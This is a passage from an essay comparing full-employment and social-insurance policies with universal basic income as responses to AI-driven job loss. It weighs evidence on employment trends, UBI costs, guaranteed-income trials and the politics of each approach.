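- work sharing, which means shorter hours in general and cutting hours instead of jobs in a recession
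- free higher education and vocational training

Paul says his list is not comprehensive, but it does not include a basic income. He was optimistic mainly because machines did not seem to be replacing workers quickly. If they were, output per hour should have been rising fast, but it had grown by only 1.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2017, compared with 2.7 percent in the postwar boom. This was a fair reply to the forecasts of 2018, but it cannot settle the question for the AI of 2026, because slow growth can come just before rapid change. Paul himself describes how factories that installed electricity around 1900 saw almost no improvement in productivity until they had reorganized their buildings and their work.

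The Economic Security Project brief of April 2026 makes fewer predictions. Its author, Becky Chao, wrote *The Affordability Framework* with Konczal, and her proposals resemble his mix of policies. She wants better unemployment insurance, partly because only 26 percent of unemployed people in 2022 had applied for it since losing their last job. She also wants more public health care, because most Americans under 65 who lose their jobs to AI would risk losing their health insurance too.

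Chao's third proposal is the income floor for displaced workers. She warns that cash should not justify replacing people or substitute for giving them a say in how employers adopt AI. Otherwise, a company that lays off a thousand people could cite the income floor as proof that it did no harm. The warning is sensible, but displaced workers need the money even if companies use it to excuse layoffs. In her brief, she also calls for employers to disclose how they use AI to monitor staff, and for rules on software that sets pay.

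### If AI can do most jobs

Full employment policy works by raising spending. The Economic Policy Institute's *Creating jobs and economic security* calls this the most important task, because no other way of creating jobs can work at scale while spending is too low. When people have more money, they eat out more, and restaurants hire cooks. But if a machine can cook for less, the restaurant buys a machine instead, and the extra spending raises output and profits without raising the demand for cooks.

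Low unemployment would not be enough to protect workers in that economy. Suppose a customer service agent earns $25 an hour, and then software becomes able to do the job equally well for $5. No employer will then pay much more than $5 for that work, so the agent can't credibly threaten to leave for a better offer. Everyone might have a job but earn too little to live on. When full employment does raise wages, it also speeds up automation, because machines become cheaper relative to workers. Paul counts this as an advantage of full employment, and it is one as long as displaced workers can find other good jobs.

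Employers would still need some people for work that machines do badly or that customers want a human to do. The government could also hire people for child care or elder care at decent wages. If a machine could do the same work for less, part of each wage would in effect be a government benefit, and a voter could reasonably ask why people should have to work to receive it.

Labor rights would weaken for the same reason as full employment. A strike hurts an employer by stopping production, which would continue if software did the work. Unions could still win notice, severance pay or a share of the profits before their members' jobs were automated. Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people, but halving someone's hours at the same hourly rate halves their pay, a problem Chao raises with the four-day week. Workers would need higher hourly pay to make up the loss at a time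 when they had the least power to demand it.

Unemployment insurance would help during the transition, but it would fail people later. States pay it for a limited time to people who have lost jobs, so it offers nothing to a 22-year-old who never finds one. Removing the time limit and the work history requirement would turn it into something close to a basic income for everyone without a job.

If most adults had no way to earn a living, the child allowance and public services would hold up best, because neither requires the recipient to have worked. Health care would become more urgent once employers stopped providing insurance. The allowance and services would need new sources of money, since taxes on wages would raise less. Konczal's reason for giving cash to children, carers and disabled people would then apply to nearly everyone. His argument therefore leads toward a UBI alongside public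 services, though he has not drawn this conclusion himself.

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, economists who share Konczal's general outlook, said in a May 2026 webinar for the Economic Policy Institute (2026) that they were not very alarmed about AI and jobs, and that the best policy was to strengthen social insurance and unions and keep unemployment down. If they were wrong and AI caused unprecedented job losses, they said, "ownership has to be redistributed". Paul, who shares that outlook, also thinks the outcome would depend on who owned the machines.

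Even the policies that would still work need political support, and the wartime day cares are a discouraging precedent. Congress opened them despite strong opposition because it needed mothers in the factories, and it stopped funding them soon after that need passed. Owners who no longer need healthy, trained workers may be less willing to pay for hospitals and schools, so voters would have to secure the taxes or public ownership without the owners' support.

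## Where Konczal and basic income advocates part, and what the evidence shows

Employers still need most of their workers in 2026, so the policies Konczal favors can still have an effect. Basic income advocates doubt that employers will keep needing so many workers. They also disagree with UBI's critics on the left about what a UBI would cost, how much power it would give workers and whether it could ever pass. People other than Konczal have made most of the arguments on both sides.

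### Jobs

Before generative AI, critics of the automation argument relied mainly on the test Paul used in 2018. If machines are replacing people, output per hour should rise fast. The think tank CEPR used this test against an *Atlantic* article on the basic income movement. Productivity had grown by 3.0 percent a year from 1947 to early 1973, but by only 1.3 percent over the latest decade. Many grocers had installed automated checkouts, yet output per hour in grocery stores had hardly changed since about 2005. CEPR wanted progressives to forget about the robots, though it accepted that a UBI might still be good policy.

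The test was never perfect, because displaced workers who end up in low-paid service jobs pull average productivity down. Machines can therefore hurt many people without changing overall productivity much.

SIEPR sorts workers by how exposed their occupations are to AI. From 2022 to 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen clearly more among the most exposed. Only 5 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many of those reported gains as losses.

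Young workers are doing worse in occupations more exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. An earlier version of the study gave 16 percent, but it used a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

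Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. SIEPR cites research finding that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help them. AI probably explains part of the gap. The Roosevelt Institute, Konczal's former employer, is more doubtful. *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026), which it published, attributes weak hiring in 2025 to a mediocre economy, but warns that years of exaggerated claims could make governments ignore what AI may do to hiring in 2035.

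The newest national figures are mixed. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, as Carbonaro reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). But the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) adds that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year, and that hourly wages rose 3 percent while prices rose 3.7 percent. The fall in real wages is awkward for Konczal's alternative, because raises should outpace inflation when workers are scarce. One year does not refute him, and unemployment was even lower in 2019, but low unemployment doesn't guarantee rising real pay.

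AI is improving much faster than these effects would suggest. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In METR's original data, it doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, a horizon of one day's work would grow to eight days' work in a year.

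Most of METR's tasks involve software, and models do worse when a task needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Many jobs need that kind of judgment, and only about a fifth of firms used AI in the Census survey that SIEPR cites, which helps explain why total employment has held up. The payroll data are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by June 2026, but they are poor evidence about 2030 because they mostly reflect the use of models much weaker than the current ones.

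Many advocates say that UBI never depended on that forecast. BIEN's *UBI was already justified*, published in June 2026, bases the case on people's need for security and for the freedom to leave a bad job or care for a child, and suggests that Yang brought up automation too early. It also argues that AI may harm people who never lose a job, such as a designer who stops getting contracts or a junior lawyer whom nobody hires. This counts against Konczal's preference for unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern, with the gap coming mainly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. A UBI would reach a graduate whom nobody hired, without requiring proof that AI was to blame.

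### Cost

Yang's plan would pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month. In *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, Pomerleau estimated that paying about 236 million people would have a gross cost of $2.8 trillion a year. Yang's proposed taxes, chiefly a 10 percent value-added tax on consumption, would raise about $1.3 trillion. Savings on other benefits would do little more than offset the revenue lost to a smaller economy, leaving a shortfall of about $1.5 trillion. Pomerleau estimated that the plan could pay for itself if the value-added tax were raised to 22 percent and the payment cut to $750 a month.

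Scott Santens, a prominent American campaigner for UBI, objects to debates that consider only the gross figure. To see why, suppose a cleaner earns $20,000 and an engineer earns $100,000, both live alone, and the government pays each of them $12,000 and adds a 20 percent tax on earnings.

| | Cleaner | Engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI received | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Extra tax paid | $4,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
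| Change in income | +$8,000 | −$8,000 | $0 |

The gross cost is $24,000, but only $8,000 moves from one person to the other. The two of them pay the remaining $16,000 in tax and get it straight back.

The same reasoning lowers the national cost. In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, Santens cites a working paper by Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach on a UBI of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child. They estimate its net cost at $605 billion to $649 billion a year, a little over 2 percent of GDP. Paying $16,000 to each of the 236 million adults in Pomerleau's count would cost $3.8 trillion gross, excluding payments for children.

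Net cost is the better measure of how much a UBI redistributes, but the gross cost still matters because the government has to collect the money through tax rates that people notice. Under Widerquist and Rossbach's plan, a single adult would lose 50 cents of the payment to taxes for each dollar of income, and so would keep at most half of each extra dollar until they reached $32,000, where the tax cancels out the payment. Pomerleau expected even Yang's lower rates to discourage enough work to reduce output by 3 percent. With a negative income tax, the government would collect and pay out much less money, but the incentive to work would still be weaker. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI*, which used an automated system of AI agents to assess 24 policies, recommends a negative income tax as the central policy in its strategy.

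Whether a UBI takes money from public services depends on what stops a government from raising more tax. If people resist only a fall in their spending money, the $16,000 that the cleaner and the engineer get straight back doesn't compete with funding for services such as hospitals, and only the engineer's other $8,000 does. If voters object to high tax rates as such, the whole 20 percent tax competes with that funding, and a government that had just added 20 points for a UBI would have trouble adding five more for child care.

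Taxes on AI would face the same problem, because a dollar spent on a UBI can't also be spent on services. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Amodei as suggesting that taxes on the relevant companies could finance a UBI if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Knight also quotes Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, who mentions child care, elder care and health care as possible uses of wealth taxes on AI's gains. If those gains were enormous, a country could afford much of both, but at present Bergmann's argument for putting services first is still persuasive.

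Yang's plan made people choose between the $1,000 and existing benefits such as food stamps. Someone who already received $1,100 a month from those programs would rationally have kept them, gaining nothing while paying the new tax on most purchases. The Nation's *Yang Doesn’t Add Up* called the plan too vague and argued that any large UBI should come with a "muscular social welfare state", which is close to Konczal's position.

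### Bargaining power

Konczal defends generous unemployment benefits because workers with another source of income can refuse bad jobs. Advocates make the same argument for UBI. In a 2014 post on Interfluidity, *The political economy of a universal basic income*, the blogger Steve Waldman wrote that $500 to $1,000 a month would let many workers hold out for a better offer. He thought this was more realistic than reviving unions, though worse in that workers would still negotiate with their employers individually. Santens adds that a UBI would act as a strike fund with no time limit.

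The size of the payment matters a great deal. If a cook with monthly bills of $2,200 and savings of $3,000 quit, the savings would last about six weeks. A UBI of $1,000 a month would stretch that to about eleven weeks, enough time for a serious job search. A UBI of $250 a month would add less than a week.

The largest recent American test of these ideas is the trial that Altman helped to fund. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes, about $29,900 on average. They randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 to receive $50 a month as a comparison group. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups should be due to the money.

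The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labor force participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by around 29 cents. People used most of the extra time for leisure, and the study found no increase in time spent on child care. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for BIEN, Mureithi (2026) reasonably says that results like these challenge the claim that a basic income inevitably makes people unwilling to work, but the decline is not trivial.

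The results on job quality are more troubling for advocates. Recipients took 0.8 months longer to find work than the comparison group, whose spells without a job averaged 7.8 months. If the extra time had given them leverage, they should have ended up in better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement, and they could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour.

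Other trials found smaller effects on work. The American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized trials with published results, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points on average. Only four of those trials gave money to at least 500 people. Small trials often produce misleading results by chance, so the OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than most of them.

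None of these trials can show what a UBI would do to wages across a whole labor market. Suppose ten people apply for a restaurant job and one of them is in a trial. If that person refuses the pay, the owner hires one of the other nine. Under a UBI all ten would have the money, and if most refused, the owner would have to offer more. Even if a trial did raise wages, it could not measure the raise, because the comparison group would get it too. The payments also stopped after three years, so giving up a steady job was risky, and nobody in the trial paid higher taxes to fund them. Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to nearly all residents, but at $1,606 in 2019 it was too small to show how a UBI would affect wages.

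Advocates can therefore still argue that a UBI would raise wages, but only from theory. The trial does show that $1,000 a month was not enough to get individual workers better jobs when everyone around them still depended on wages as much as before.

A right to quit is also of little use against an employer who wants fewer workers. Liu gives the example of self-checkout machines, which retailers chose to shift work from paid staff to customers. A cashier who resigned in protest would only have spared the store a layoff. Liu worries that a UBI could even speed up such decisions, since firms would know that the state would support the people they replaced. Liu's proposed remedies, including stronger unions and employee ownership, would give workers a say before the machines were installed. A UBI doesn't prevent any of these reforms, and people with some income that doesn't depend on their jobs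 may find it easier to fight for them.

### Politics

Waldman wrote his 2014 post in reply to the economist Max Sawicky, who favored social insurance and thought UBI was a distraction. In the passage Waldman quotes, Sawicky says the discussion "uses up scarce political oxygen" and a basic income "isn't going to happen". Sawicky also believed voters support social insurance because it seems fair to them that what people get depends on what they have paid in.

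Waldman thought Sawicky was judging feasibility by the past. Same-sex marriage and legal marijuana had seemed impossible until shortly before they began to spread. Americans distrusted their government, and a UBI requires less of it than public housing or health care does, because officials don't have to decide who deserves help or what people should buy. He also denied that contributions explain a program's popularity. What people receive from Medicare depends only loosely on what they pay in, yet politicians don't dare cut it. He thought a program survives when enough voters benefit from it. He cited Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, whose "paradox of redistribution" holds that countries that aim benefits only at the poor tend to reduce poverty less, because the middle class has no reason to defend those benefits.

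Konczal used similar reasoning when he supported a child allowance for all families. Waldman's plan would also do fairly well by Konczal's standard of market dependency. It would replace food stamps and some cash welfare but leave health programs alone, because, as Waldman says, markets organize health care badly. Food stamps already pay for groceries in ordinary shops, so replacing them with enough cash would create little new dependency on markets.

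Twelve years later, Sawicky's prediction has held, since the United States still has no UBI. Public opinion also seems to favor his side. *AI could destroy the labor market* (Bruenig 2026) cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the response to AI unemployment to be "creating good-paying jobs" and 17 percent preferred "direct income support". The wording favors the first answer, because few people would turn down a good-paying job, but it probably doesn't explain the whole 37-point gap.

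Bruenig, who defended basic income against Robeyns in 2013, now objects to the search for special AI policies. He argues that AI's direct effects, such as students using it to cheat, may need new solutions, but that the "most boring, well-established" social democratic policies will work perfectly well for its effects on who gets income and wealth. This is persuasive for a country that already has public health care, child benefits and support for people with no work record. The United States lacks much of that, so following Bruenig's advice there would still require a large expansion of government.

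Santens was answering the journalist Eduardo Porter, who had argued in *The Guardian* for wage subsidies instead of a UBI. Santens objects that a wage subsidy gives nothing to someone who cares for a relative without pay. He expects AI to disrupt perhaps 10 to 25 percent of jobs, and he wants a UBI as a floor under people's earnings, not a substitute for them. He also wants universal health care, shorter working weeks, stronger collective bargaining rights and, if necessary, public jobs.

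Konczal supports much of that list, so the remaining disagreement is largely about order. Santens thinks a UBI would make the other reforms easier to win, because people with a secure income have more time and energy for politics. In 2016 Konczal proposed starting with a child allowance, a higher minimum wage and paid leave, and working toward a UBI from there. Konczal's order looks safer in a country where many people get health insurance through an employer, because a monthly check would not replace that insurance if they lost their jobs.
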